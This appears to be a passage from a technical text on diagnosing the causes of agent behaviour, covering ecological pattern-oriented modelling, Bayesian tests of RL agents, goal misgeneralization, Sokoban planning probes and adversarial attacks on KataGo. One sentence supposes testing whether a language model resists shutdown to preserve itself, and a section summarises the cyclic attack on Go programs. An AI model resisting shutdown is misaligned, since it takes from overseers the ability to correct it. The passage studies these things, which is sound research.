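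If a proposed explanation of a behaviour is right, the behaviour should depend on the factors in that explanation and on little else. *AI Finds A Way* describes a case that meets the first of these conditions. Peter Whidden trained an agent to play the video game Pokémon Red and rewarded it for every screen that differed enough from those it had already seen. The agent left its starting room, then stayed in one part of the first town. Whidden noticed that this area had moving water, flowers and people, which supplied an endless stream of slightly new screens. This explanation implied that the behaviour depended on the threshold for counting a screen as new, and when Whidden raised that threshold slightly, the agent went off to explore the map.

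The table applies the same question to four cases.

| Behaviour and proposed cause | Changes that should affect it | Changes that should not |
|---|---|---|
| The robot turns left because it discounts later rewards | A higher discount factor; a more valuable large parcel | A different order in its list of moves |
| Cooperators survive on a grid because they cluster together | A bigger gain from defecting; new random neighbours every round | Updating players one at a time |
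| The Pokémon agent stays put because moving scenery earns novelty rewards | A higher threshold; frozen scenery | Different scenery that moves just as much |
| The NetHack agent eats molds because the check accepts a hallucinated Oracle | A check that rejects hallucinations | A mold in a different part of the first level |

Nowak and May's explanation fails in the last column when b is between 1.8 and 2, and passes for some lower values. The same reasoning applies to more practical disputes. If pricing programs keep prices high to avoid later retaliation, prices should fall when the programs give little weight to future profits, but slightly smaller steps between permitted prices should make little difference. If a language model resists shutdown to preserve itself, it should still resist after a rewording that changes neither its instructions nor the consequences.

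Changes in the last column can still mislead, because they may stop the agent from learning. Klissarov and colleagues found that agents reached the Oracle, real or hallucinated, much less consistently when a smaller version of Llama 2 supplied the preferences. The faulty check was the same in every case, so this was probably because the agents were less skilled. Before treating a lost behaviour as an artefact, researchers should check that the agent can still play competently. They can also take an agent that already shows the behaviour, change only the incentive and continue its training, which avoids the risk that a new agent never discovers the strategy.

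## Can several patterns together single out the cause?

One symptom can have many causes. The corridor robot turns left if a loop skips the sixth square, if γ is 0.7 or if it never explored, and watching it turn left repeatedly won't show which explanation is right. Ecologists have a similar difficulty with animals and forests, and they address it with pattern-oriented modelling, which judges rival explanations by whether each reproduces several independent patterns at once.

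*Pattern-oriented modeling of agent-based complex systems* (Grimm, Revilla and colleagues, 2005) presents comparing models against several patterns as a general strategy for finding out how such systems work internally. A later review, *From theory to practice in pattern-oriented modelling* (Gallagher, Chudzinska and colleagues, 2021), explains how to apply it. A pattern is any clearly recognisable regularity, and ecologists treat it as a sign of the process that produced it. Ecologists look for patterns at several levels, such as the movements of one animal, the size of a population and the mix of species in a landscape. When they are unsure how part of the system works, they write rival versions of that part, called submodels. They run each submodel in an otherwise identical simulation and keep those that reproduce all the patterns.

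A vague pattern, such as a rising trend, reveals little by itself because many different processes could produce it. But several vague patterns together can be as informative as one precise measurement. If a wrong explanation has an even chance of reproducing each of six independent patterns, it has only a 1 in 64 chance of reproducing all six.

Gallagher and colleagues add that a model must reproduce a pattern for the right reasons. As a crowded stand of plants grows, many die and the average size of the survivors rises along a characteristic line as density falls. A modeller who programmed that line in as a formula would get a perfect match that explained nothing. If the line appears without the formula when simulated plants compete with their neighbours for light, the match is evidence about the process.

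### Where trout feed

Railsback and Harvey (2002), in *Analysis of Habitat-Selection Rules Using an Individual-Based Model*, asked how trout choose where to feed. They simulated a 184-metre stretch of a Californian creek, divided into cells with different depths and currents. Each day, every fish compared the cells within 200 body lengths and moved to the best one. Larger fish ate first, and smaller ones got what was left.

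The researchers tried three definitions of "best". In one version, the fish maximised that day's growth. In another, they maximised their chance of surviving the day's dangers, such as predators and strong currents. In the third, they maximised expected maturity, which is a product of three quantities:

expected maturity = chance of surviving those dangers for 90 days × chance of not starving in that time × fraction of adult size reached by the end.

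To work this out, each fish assumed that the next 90 days would be like today.

Railsback and Harvey left out a fourth rule, which minimises the risk of death divided by growth, because it gives nonsensical results when a fish is losing weight. If growth is −0.1 grams a day, a daily risk of 0.01 gives a ratio of −0.1 and a risk of 0.02 gives a ratio of −0.2. The fish would choose the more dangerous place because its ratio is lower.

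They then compared the simulated fish with six patterns that other researchers had observed in real trout. Maximising growth reproduced three of the patterns, maximising survival reproduced two, and maximising expected maturity reproduced all six. Both simpler rules failed to reproduce two patterns: trout change their feeding places when the temperature changes and when the food supply changes.

An invented example shows why food matters. An adult trout can feed in a safe place, where its chance of surviving each day is 0.999, or in a richer but riskier one, where it is 0.997. Over 90 days, these chances compound to 0.914 and 0.763. When food is plentiful everywhere, the fish won't starve in either place, so the safe place gives the higher expected maturity. Now suppose a shortage cuts the chance of not starving to 0.3 in the safe place and 0.9 in the richer one. Multiplying the two chances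 for each place gives 0.274 and 0.687, so a fish that maximises expected maturity moves to the richer place. A fish that maximises daily survival would stay in the safe place throughout, and one that maximises growth would have been in the richer place from the start.

This is good evidence for expected maturity over the other two rules. Railsback had helped to propose the idea in 1999, and the team calibrated the simulation to realistic growth and death rates, not to the six patterns. But the two decisive patterns overlap, because in the simulation warm water raises the energy a fish uses and scarce food lowers the energy it takes in. A rule that handles one will probably handle the other. The 90-day horizon also matters, because with a ten-day horizon starvation is unlikely and expected maturity gives much the same choices as daily survival. Horizons longer than 90 days change little.

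### A valley without households

A model can fit a single pattern extremely well and still leave its cause open. Axtell and Epstein helped to build Artificial Anasazi, a simulation of maize farmers in Long House Valley, Arizona, from about 800 to 1350. Archaeologists had estimated how many households lived there over the centuries, and researchers had used tree rings, pollen and sediments to work out how much maize each hectare could have produced each year. In the simulation, a household of five needs 800 kg of maize a year. When its stores and expected harvest fall short, it moves to the nearest suitable free plot, or leaves the valley if there isn't one.

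An early version of the model had far too many households. In *Population growth and collapse in a multiagent model of the Kayenta Anasazi*, Axtell, Epstein and colleagues (2002) searched for the values of eight settings that best matched the archaeological curve. Six controlled when households died, stopped having children and split, and two controlled the average harvest and its variability. With those values, the simulated population closely followed the real one, including much of its decline. The team concluded that their account "goes a long way toward explaining this history".

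Janssen (2009), in *Understanding Artificial Anasazi*, rebuilt the simulation and compared it with the valley's carrying capacity, the number of plots that could each feed one household in a given year. Carrying capacity serves as a null model, a comparison system that lacks the proposed cause, because it has no families, births or moves. Janssen found that the good fit came from the two harvest settings, and that adding the households' behaviour improved it only modestly. The best-fitting harvest multiplier was also nearly the same in both cases, at 0.56 with households and either 0.54 or 0.56 without them, depending on the measure of fit.

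A rough calculation shows that those two settings can shrink the population to almost any size. Good valley land yields 821 kg per hectare in an ordinary year. The calculation assumes that soil quality varies between plots around an average of 1, with a standard deviation equal to the variability setting. At the original values, a multiplier of 1 and a variability of 0.1, about 60% of such plots produce the 800 kg a household needs. With a multiplier of 0.56 and a variability of 0.4, only about 3% do. The population's rises and falls come from the reconstructed climate, which the modellers supplied as an input.

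Gunaratne and Garibay (2020) show in *Evolutionary model discovery of causal factors behind the socio-agricultural behavior* that the curve can't be used to determine how households chose their farms either. Their program generated thousands of rules by combining nine factors, such as soil quality and distance, with different assumptions about which plots a household knew of. Rules that favoured good land near other households, or in a different part of the valley, fitted the curve better than the original rule of taking the nearest plot. Their claim that this falsifies the original rule is too strong, because they judged the new rules by the same curve, and Janssen had already shown that households' behaviour contributes little to the fit. A better reason to believe their result is that it agrees with other archaeological evidence of organised communities.

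Axtell and colleagues' maps show a second pattern: the simulated settlements moved north over the centuries, as the real ones did. This would support the households' rules only if a map of the fertile plots alone did not show the same shift.

### What changes for a trained agent

An ecologist uses a simulation to explain real trout, but engineers studying a trained agent want to explain the surprising behaviour of the program itself. The patterns are therefore facts about the agent, and the rival submodels are explanations of its behaviour. An explanation passes if it predicts what the agent does, even if nobody in the real world would behave that way.

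The closest ecological precedent is probably *Post-Hoc Pattern-Oriented Testing and Tuning of an Existing Large Model* (Topping, Dalkvist and Grimm, 2012), which applied the method to an existing, complicated simulation of field voles. Most earlier work had used patterns to build new, simpler models. However, the researchers still wanted their simulation to match real voles.

Engineers have two advantages over ecologists. They can create the patterns they need by moving a treasure or removing a hazard, while ecologists often have to wait for an event such as a drought. They can also build an exact version of each explanation by planting the suspected fault in a working training program and seeing how the resulting agents behave. The levels they can examine are the reward at one step, the agent's estimates, its choices in an episode and the results of many training runs, rather than animals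 and populations.

### Three reasons to take the small treasure

The benchmark that Rachum and colleagues propose includes a six-by-six grid with large treasures worth 10 points, small ones worth 1 and pits that deduct 5. We can adapt it by placing a small treasure one step from the agent and a large one four steps away, and ending the episode when the agent reaches a treasure or a pit. The designers expect the agent to fetch the large treasure, but it takes the small one.

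Three things could explain why an agent prefers small treasures. The first is a bug in which code left over from another project clips every reward to 1. The second is a discount factor of 0.3, which the designers believed was 0.99. If they reported that such agents prefer small treasures, the finding would be an artefact. The third is that the preference is a sensible strategy, because heading for the large treasure carries a 60% chance of ending in a pit. Under the first two explanations, the agent can avoid the pits.

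Rewards are discounted as in the corridor, except that the first step now counts too, which doesn't affect which option is better. With clipped rewards, the small treasure is worth 0.99 and the large one 0.99⁴, or 0.96. With a discount factor of 0.3, they are worth 0.3 and 10 × 0.3⁴, or 0.081. With the pits, and assuming that a fall also happens on the fourth step, the large treasure is worth

0.99⁴ × (0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 5) = 0.96,

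against 0.99 for the small one. All three explanations predict the small treasure. Rachum and colleagues' list also includes a fault that cuts the large reward from 10 to 1.5, but that can't explain this agent, since 1.5 × 0.99⁴ is 1.44 and the agent should go for the large treasure.

The engineers use two new layouts to tell the three possible causes apart. In the first, both treasures are one step away and there are no pits. The second also has no pits, but the treasures are at their original distances. The engineers train new agents on each layout without changing the code or settings. Each cell of the table gives the value of the small treasure, the value of the large one, and the predicted choice, in that order.

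| Explanation | Original layout | Both one step away, no pits | Original distances, no pits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards clipped to 1 | 0.99, 0.96: small | 0.99, 0.99: indifferent | 0.99, 0.96: small |
| Discount factor of 0.3 | 0.3, 0.081: small | 0.3, 3: large | 0.3, 0.081: small |
| 60% risk of a pit | 0.99, 0.96: small | 0.99, 9.9: large | 0.99, 9.61: large |

Neither test is enough by itself, because the first can't distinguish a low discount factor from the pits, and the second can't distinguish a low discount factor from clipping. Together, they give a different pair of results for each possible cause.

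If the engineers can read the agent's estimates as well as watch its choices, the last layout is enough to identify the cause, because the estimate for the large treasure should be 0.96, 0.081 or 9.61, depending on the cause. They can also check the pit explanation directly by sending agents towards the large treasure and counting the falls. That explanation only works if the risk of falling is at least 59.8%, because below that the large treasure is worth more than the small one.

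### How sure should the engineers be?

Real agents don't always make the choice that theory predicts. Bayes' rule allows for this:

P(cause | results) = P(results | cause) × P(cause) / (sum of the same product over all the listed causes).

P(cause) is the probability the engineers gave a cause before the tests. P(results | cause), the likelihood, is how often that cause would produce the results they saw.

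Suppose all three causes seemed equally probable. An agent takes the better treasure 90% of the time, or is equally likely to take either if it is indifferent. The engineers train one agent on each new layout. The agent in the first test takes the large treasure, and the agent in the second takes the small one.

| Explanation | Likelihood of large in the first test | Likelihood of small in the second | Product | Probability after both tests |
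|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards clipped to 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 33% |
| Discount factor of 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 60% |
| 60% risk of a pit | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 7% |

These results exactly match the predictions for a low discount factor, but clipping is still as probable as it was at the start. An agent made indifferent by clipping takes the large treasure half the time, so one such choice is poor evidence against clipping. If the engineers train ten agents for each test, and nine of the ten make the same choices as before, the probability of a low discount factor rises to 97.5%. The probability of clipping falls to 2.5%, and the pits are practically ruled out as the cause.

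The starting probabilities also matter. If the engineers know that their code came from an Atari project, where clipping is common, they might give clipping 80% and the other causes 10% each. Clipping would then stay at 80% with one agent per test, but with ten, a low discount factor would still become the most likely cause, at 83%.

The 90% figure is only an assumption, and it is probably too high for clipping in the second test, where a partly trained agent could easily confuse the values of 0.99 and 0.96. Gallagher and colleagues note that modellers often can't calculate likelihoods for agent-based models, and they point to approximate Bayesian methods as an alternative. In the simplest of these, researchers simulate each explanation many times and count how often the results come close to the real ones. Here, the engineers could train 50 agents with a discount factor of 0.3. If 41 of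 them took the small treasure in the second test, the likelihood would be about 0.82.

### Ten results that count as one

The jump from 60% to 97.5% depends on the ten agents being independent. Suppose the engineers instead run a single frozen policy ten times on the first layout, and it takes the large treasure every time. If the policy always makes the same choice in the same situation, the last nine runs add no evidence. A policy trained on clipped rewards would break the tie the same way each time, so its chance of taking the large treasure ten times in a row is one half. If the engineers treated the runs as independent, they would calculate that chance as about one in a thousand.

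Training with new random seeds solves this problem. Swapping the treasures' positions also helps, because an indifferent agent that always goes left will then switch treasures. Measurement faults are harder to notice. If the logging code mixes up the two treasures, every test will be wrong in the same direction, and adding tests will only make the wrong explanation look better.

Patterns are also weaker evidence for an explanation if the engineers already knew them when they thought of it. After seeing an agent take the large treasure in one test and the small one in the next, they might suggest that it avoids the edges of the grid. If they devised that explanation to fit those results, the results don't support it. Gallagher and colleagues advise modellers to keep some patterns back for testing, and to avoid criteria so strict that a model has to reproduce random noise. Ecologists often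 have too few patterns to keep any back, but engineers can create a new layout in minutes. They should write down what each explanation predicts, and what result would count as a failure, before running the agent in it.

### Causes missing from the list

Bayes' rule divides all the probability among the listed causes, so the 97.5% holds only if one of the three is right. In this example, too little exploration, an ordinary fault that nobody listed, fits the results as well as a discount factor of 0.3 does. An agent that explores too little will find both treasures when they are one step away and take the large one. When the large treasure is four steps away, it may settle for the small one, as the corridor robot did.

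Raising the value of the large treasure distinguishes the two, as it did in the corridor. At 100 points, an agent with a discount factor of 0.3 values it at 0.81 and should fetch it. The engineers might not think of this test if they trusted the 97.5%. It is safer to reserve some probability for "something else" and to look for a new explanation whenever every listed cause predicts the results badly.

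Two causes can also act together. If the rewards are clipped and the discount factor is 0.3, agents will be indifferent in the first test and take the small treasure in the second, just as if clipping were the only fault. The engineers will remove the clipping, but the agent will still take the small treasure. They should therefore repeat the original task after every repair and restart the diagnosis if the symptom remains.

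### Frozen policies on unfamiliar layouts

Testing the frozen policy avoids training new agents, but its choices on a new layout may have little to do with the reason for its original behaviour. A policy trained on only one layout may have learned just to step left. Even if the pits were the reason that training produced this habit, the policy will still step left and take the small treasure when they are removed, and the engineers would wrongly rule them out as the cause.

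A policy can also handle a new layout competently while pursuing the wrong goal. Suppose the large treasure was always the nearer one during training, and the agent learned to go to the nearest treasure. On the original layout it takes the small one. In the first test it is indifferent, and in the second it takes the small one again, as an agent trained on clipped rewards would. Clipping makes all treasures give the same reward, so the nearest one is the best choice on any layout without pits, and no such test of the frozen policy can tell the two causes apart. The engineers have to look beyond the policy's behavior, and the easiest check is to print the reward that reaches the learning algorithm when the agent takes a large treasure. It will be 1 if the code clips rewards and 10 if it doesn't.

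Before relying on a frozen policy's behavior in new layouts, engineers should test it on a layout where all the explanations predict the same behavior. For example, the layout could have a single large treasure four steps away and no pits. The agent should fetch the treasure under any of the three original explanations. If it wanders about or walks into a wall, it probably can't handle the new layout, and its choices in the other two tests are not evidence for any of the causes.

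## What shows that an agent is following a strategy?

To call a behaviour a strategy is to predict how the agent will act in situations nobody has observed yet. A strategy should respond to its consequences, carry over to new situations that offer the same consequences, and disappear once it stops benefiting the agent. Winning alone is not enough evidence of a strategy, since the StarCraft agents that never saw the enemy also won.

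### Mice, rocks and frozen policies

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that is the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would not grow if the pipe were wider.

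Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, and one time in four it slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right nine times in ten. Choosing right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and choosing left with probability 0.30. Left becomes the better choice if the cheese is usually on the left, or if the cheese's odds stay the same but the mouse slips three times in four. A mouse that has merely learned to head for the usual cheese square would choose correctly after the first change but not after the second.

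The mouse can adapt only if it finds out about the change, and a frozen policy often can't do so. Kenton and colleagues conclude that a trained policy is generally not an agent under their definition, while the training process that produced it is. They say much the same of a thermostat, which would carry on as before if somebody rewired the heater to cool the room. Designers who knew about the rewiring would have built a different one.

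Engineers who claim to have found a strategy should say whether it belongs to the training process or to the finished policy. A language model can sometimes adapt even when its weights are frozen, because investigators can use the prompt to tell it what has changed.

### Is a goal only a convenient description?

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we may attribute goals to a system when doing so helps to predict its behaviour. Their measure scores how much it helps. The researcher proposes a goal by giving each outcome a utility U, then works out how agents of every level of competence would pursue it. For a single choice, an agent with competence β takes action a with probability

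π(a) = exp(β·U(a)) / (sum of exp(β·U) over all the actions).

At β = 0 the agent acts at random, and as β grows it takes the best action more reliably. The researcher picks the β that best predicts the real system's actions. The score is the average of ln π(a) over the actions the system takes, minus the same average for random guessing.

Suppose a mouse can see the cheese and goes towards it 80% of the time. Getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it −1. The best β is ln 2, which predicts exactly 80%. The average log-probability is then 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50, against −0.69 for a coin flip, so the score is 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese and one that always goes away from it both score 0.69, the maximum here, because consistent avoidance is just as unlikely to be an accident as consistent pursuit.

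The score falls, as it should, when a goal is easy to reach by luck. But it depends only on what the system does in the situations it encounters. In the original corridor, the robot that never explored gets the same score for "fetch the small parcel" as a robot that compared both ends and chose the small parcel. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that interventions like those Kenton and colleagues use might separate true goals from spurious ones. They also warn that a low score may only mean researchers measured the wrong outcome.

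Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that scores meant to measure it only show how well a formal model fits a system. They ask whether a mouse seeking cheese wants this particular piece or any cheese, and whether getting cheese tomorrow would satisfy it. If every path leads into the same black hole, a mouse determined to reach it looks just like one wandering at random.

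No set of observations singles out one description of a goal, but a diagnosis seldom requires one. We can find out whether the mouse would still go right with the cheese on the left, even if "wanting cheese" is only a convenient phrase.

### Changing one feature at a time

*Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2021) shows how to answer such questions by experiment. In one example, an agent walks up a T-shaped maze with a grass or sand floor to collect a pill at the left or right end. The researchers trained agent A only in mazes where the pill was always on one side if the floor was grass and on the other if it was sand. They trained agent B on all four combinations of floor and pill position.

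In the mazes that A knows, both agents nearly always find the pill, so watching them reveals no difference. The researchers therefore picked one of these mazes at random, then randomly decided whether to move the pill to the other end without changing the floor. They let the agent finish and recorded where it went. They also varied the floor independently of the pill and estimated the probabilities from 1,000 runs.

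| Situation | A goes left | B goes left |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar maze with the pill on the left | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| Researchers put the pill on the left, whatever the floor | 53.6% | 99.6% |
| Researchers lay the floor that used to mean "left", wherever the pill is | 99.6% | 51.5% |

Agent A follows the floor and agent B follows the pill. The random draw is essential because it breaks the link between the pill and everything that used to appear with it. If the researchers had moved the pill only in mazes with one type of floor, the pill and the floor would still have been partly linked.

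Another experiment tested memory. A cue at the start of a wide corridor showed which end held the reward, and the agents could see only the squares next to them. Two agents chose correctly at least 97% of the time. Near the end of the corridor, the researchers pushed each agent across to the opposite wall. The first agent still chose correctly 99.6% of the time. The second was right in only 10.7% of runs with one cue and 0.4% with the other cue. It had no internal memory and had kept track of the cue by walking along the wall on the correct side.

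In both cases, someone first had to suspect that the agent was relying on the floor or the wall. Déletang and colleagues note that moving the reward can expose a problem fairly easily, but finding out what the agent relies on instead can be much harder.

### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a video game in which the agent starts on the left and dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on varied levels that always had the coin at the far right, next to a wall. They then put the coin in random places. The agents still handled the obstacles well but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

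This is called goal misgeneralization. The agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue something other than the reward it was trained on. Unlike in reward hacking, the agent earns little reward. The reward was also specified correctly, since the agent received it only for reaching the coin. But in the training levels, reaching the coin always meant reaching the end.

"Move right" and "move to the wall" both fit this behaviour, so the researchers made the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it passed through and kept going right. But the critic, the part of the agent that estimates future reward, gave its highest values just before the wall. Reading those estimates in CoinRun would therefore have suggested the wrong goal, moving to the wall. The same check revealed the robot's preferences in the corridor example because the robot chose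 its moves from its estimates.

Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeats the experiment and reports that spreading the coins over the last fifth of each level was enough for the agent to collect them anywhere. These results support the explanation that too little variety in training caused the failure, and they show that a small increase in variety can change what an agent pursues.

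### Keys with nothing to open

An agent should also drop a strategy that no longer helps it get the reward, and three experiments with keys test this. Déletang and colleagues trained one agent in rooms where a closed door always blocked the reward. It still fetched the key when the door was open. Another agent, trained with both open and closed doors, took the key only when it needed it.

Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for opening chests, and opening each one used up a key. In training, there were twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half of the keys were useless.

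In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the language model GPT-OSS-20B on mazes drawn in text. Rotating or mirroring the maze, or swapping its start and goal, made no statistically significant difference, so the model wasn't just repeating a habit such as "go right". When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal every time. With the door removed, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. The prompt explained the symbols for keys and doors, which may have suggested that the key mattered.

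In the first two experiments, collecting keys had led to reward during training, so the training process reinforced it because of its consequences. But the finished policies had learned to seek the key itself. The language model's case is milder, because it usually didn't collect the useless key.

### Reading a plan and rewriting it

Behaviour alone may not distinguish an agent that works out a route from one that recognises a familiar pattern. Researchers have therefore looked inside networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make the level unsolvable. One network they studied processes the board several times before each move, and nobody gave it a model of the game to plan with.

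In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) first tried to read out the agent's plans. They trained linear probes, which are simple formulas that take the network's internal numbers for one square and predict what will happen there. One probe predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off the square, if it ever did. Another predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square. Both did far better than similar formulas that used only the picture of the board. The predictions formed routes from boxes to targets when drawn on the board, and they became more accurate when the researchers made the agent wait before moving.

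Next, they altered the agent's plans in levels with a short route and a long one, where the agent normally took the short one. They changed the network's internal numbers to mark the short route's squares as "never" and the start of the long route as the way to go. The agent itself then took the long route in 90% to 99% of attempts, and it pushed a box along the long route in 56% to 81%, depending on which of the network's three layers they altered. Random changes of similar size produced these results in 28% to 34% and 4% to 32% of attempts, respectively.

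The second step matters because a network can contain information that it doesn't use. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues ran similar tests on harder levels. Their probe for the agent's own movements scored 72 out of 100 on a standard measure of accuracy, but altering what it read produced the intended move only 7% of the time on average. The probe for box movements scored 86, and altering what it read worked 49% of the time. The plan seems to consist mainly of where the boxes will go.

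The later study *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains part of the gap. The probes had partly relied on internal numbers that were merely correlated with the plan. The network has 96 channels, each holding one number per square, and the researchers identified 59 of them as storing the plan. Erasing the contents of these 59 channels cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37. Erasing a random 37 of the 59 still cut it by 41.3%, so the larger number of channels doesn't explain the difference.

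The 2025 study also describes how the plan forms. Connections in the network extend routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Obstacles produce negative values that travel back along a blocked route and erase it. When two routes compete, the stronger suppresses the weaker. If this explanation is right, cutting the connections between the two routes should let both survive, and it did. The researchers found the same mechanisms in four more networks trained from other random seeds.

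It is less clear whether this counts as search, meaning that the network compares several plans and picks the best. The 2024 study found strong evidence of a plan but very little of search. The competing routes found later strengthen the case for search, although the network doesn't seem to add up the reward for each route. The agent loses 0.1 points per step, but the channels don't record a route's length. The network tends to take shorter routes because they connect first.

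Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, gave a team of AI agents the trained Sokoban player and the research question, but not the results. On average, the team recovered 8.33 of Bush and colleagues' 11 main findings. It did better at reading out plans than at altering them, and it missed the two-way planning. The original paper may have been in the underlying models' training data, but memory of it probably wasn't the main reason for the team's success, since rival research systems built on the same families of models recovered only 6% to 19% of the findings.

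Sokoban is an unusually easy case because the network's internal grid matches the board, so researchers know which square to inspect. Arghal and colleagues also decoded a rough map and planned moves from their language model, and the model's actions broadly agreed with them. That agreement is weaker evidence than rewriting the agent's plan and seeing it follow the new one.

### Messages that change nothing

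Agents that learn to send each other messages raise the same problem. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (2019) separates two requirements: positive signalling, where a message depends statistically on what the sender observes or does, and positive listening, where a message changes what the receiver does. Agents sometimes learn to signal even though their messages don't change what the receiver does. *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (2021) starts from this result.

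Suppose two robots are in the corridor, and the first sees which end holds the large parcel and sends "left" or "right". If the second robot can also see the parcels, its moves may match the messages perfectly even if it ignores them, just as agent A's choices matched the pill while it followed the floor. To test whether the second robot uses the messages, researchers should change only the message and leave the parcels where they are.

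The formal definition compares the receiver's behaviour after a real message with its behaviour after a blank one, and a difference for any single message is enough. This is easy to satisfy, since a receiver that has never seen a blank message may behave oddly because the input is unfamiliar. A fairer test is to replace "left" with "right", which the receiver already knows, and the change in behaviour should also make sense. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020), a survey, also treats the causal influence of messages on the receiver's actions as the decisive measure.

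### A superhuman player with a blind spot

Strong Go programs can fail badly in certain situations. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a program trained to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. It won with a "cyclic" attack, in which KataGo builds a ring of stones and the attacker surrounds and captures it. The attack could succeed even when KataGo's search made ten million visits to positions before each move. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned to play the attack without a computer's help and used it to beat several superhuman programs.

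KataGo's developer added examples of such attacks to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a new cyclic attacker still won 65% of its games against a version from December 2023. After further training, another attacker won 56% against a version from May 2024 that made 65,536 visits per move. A human can easily handle the shapes involved correctly.

KataGo's strategy for winning still seems real, since it compares possible continuations before every move and beats almost everyone else. Its losses are better explained by a misjudgement of the safety of these rings, which further search often doesn't correct because it relies on the same misjudgement.

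### When an agent fails the test

The Go attacks support an objection to all these tests: an agent that has a strategy may still fail them because it generalises poorly. Déletang and colleagues trained one agent to collect a reward that was always in the southern quarter of a room. When they moved the reward, the agent collected it 71% of the time in the west, 51% in the east and 23% in the north. The agent may have been pursuing the reward with a skill that faded in unfamiliar places, or it may have headed south as usual and sometimes met the reward by chance. The success rates are consistent with both explanations. The agent's path might help to distinguish them, since an agent pursuing the reward should set off towards it even if it later gets lost.

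Langosco and colleagues offer a formal way to separate wrong goals from lost skills. They calculate how probable a path is if the agent is pursuing some goal, and if it is following a fixed rule with no goal. In a small grid, a policy that went to the goal's old location had a 99.99% probability of pursuing a goal, while a policy that had memorised one route and got stuck when its starting point moved had only 7%. On the original layout, both would have taken the same successful path, which scored 99.99%, so the calculation doesn't replace testing the agent on a changed layout. It also quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

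Testing the agent's abilities separately is usually easier. Rajcic and Søgaard describe a method by Everitt and colleagues that first measures what an agent can do, then compares its behaviour with the best it could achieve with those abilities. If an agent can recognise a pill and walk to it but doesn't do so when the floor changes, lack of skill is a poor explanation for the failure.

The CoinRun agent could clearly run and jump. Adding or removing the coin made no significant difference to its critic's value estimates anywhere, even at the end of the level, where the coin had been throughout training. The critic, at least, had never learned to value the coin, so the agent's behaviour can't be explained entirely by a failure to recognise a coin in an unfamiliar location, the middle of a level.

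## In a group of agents, what caused the outcome?

Two delivery robots keep colliding in a warehouse doorway. The first never slows down and the second never gives way. One of them may collide with every robot it meets, or only this pair may collide. The cause may also be the rules of the group, for example if the robots can't announce where they are going or the simulator always moves the first robot before the second. An engineer who tests each robot alone in the doorway will see no collision.

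These causes are harder to separate because each robot learned while the other was changing. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) explain in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* that many learning algorithms are then no longer guaranteed to converge, and that agents can become too specialised to the partners they trained with.

Chance can mislead a pair of agents even when each agent's own choices look representative. *Centralized Adaptive Sampling for Reliable Co-Training of Independent Multi-Agent Policies* (2025) gives an example in which two agents each choose A or B with equal probability. Compared with its average result, the first agent gains 7 if both choose A, loses 3 if both choose B, loses 5 if only it chooses A, and gains 1 if only it chooses B. On average it gains 1 from choosing A and loses 1 from choosing B, so it should learn to prefer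 A. But suppose that in four rounds the agents never match, and each chooses A twice and B twice. The first agent has then lost 5 every time it chose A and gained 1 every time it chose B, so it shifts towards B. Each agent tried both actions equally often, as it should have, so the bad luck is visible only when their choices are compared round by round.

### Swapping one agent at a time

To find out whether one robot is responsible, engineers can freeze both policies and replay the same episodes with one robot replaced. The substitute should be able to do the job and normally avoid collisions. The engineers then replace only the other robot, and finally both.

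The Shapley value, named after the economist Lloyd Shapley, turns such results into a share for each agent. Let v be the proportion of replays that end in a collision when the listed robots are the originals and substitutes fill the other places. The first robot's share is the average difference it makes over the two orders in which the originals could join:

φ₁ = ½ [v(1) − v(none)] + ½ [v(1, 2) − v(2)].

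Suppose the robots collide every time the two originals meet, and never otherwise. Then φ₁ = ½ (0 − 0) + ½ (1 − 0) = ½, and the second robot's share is also ½. Neither robot causes half a collision, or any collision, without the other. A second number measures what the shares hide:

interaction = v(1, 2) − v(1) − v(2) + v(none).

| Cause | v(none) | v(1) | v(2) | v(1, 2) | Shapley values | Interaction |
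|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both robots together | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | ½, ½ | 1 |
| Each robot adds half | 0 | ½ | ½ | 1 | ½, ½ | 0 |
| Either robot is enough | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | ½, ½ | −1 |
| The first robot | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 0 |
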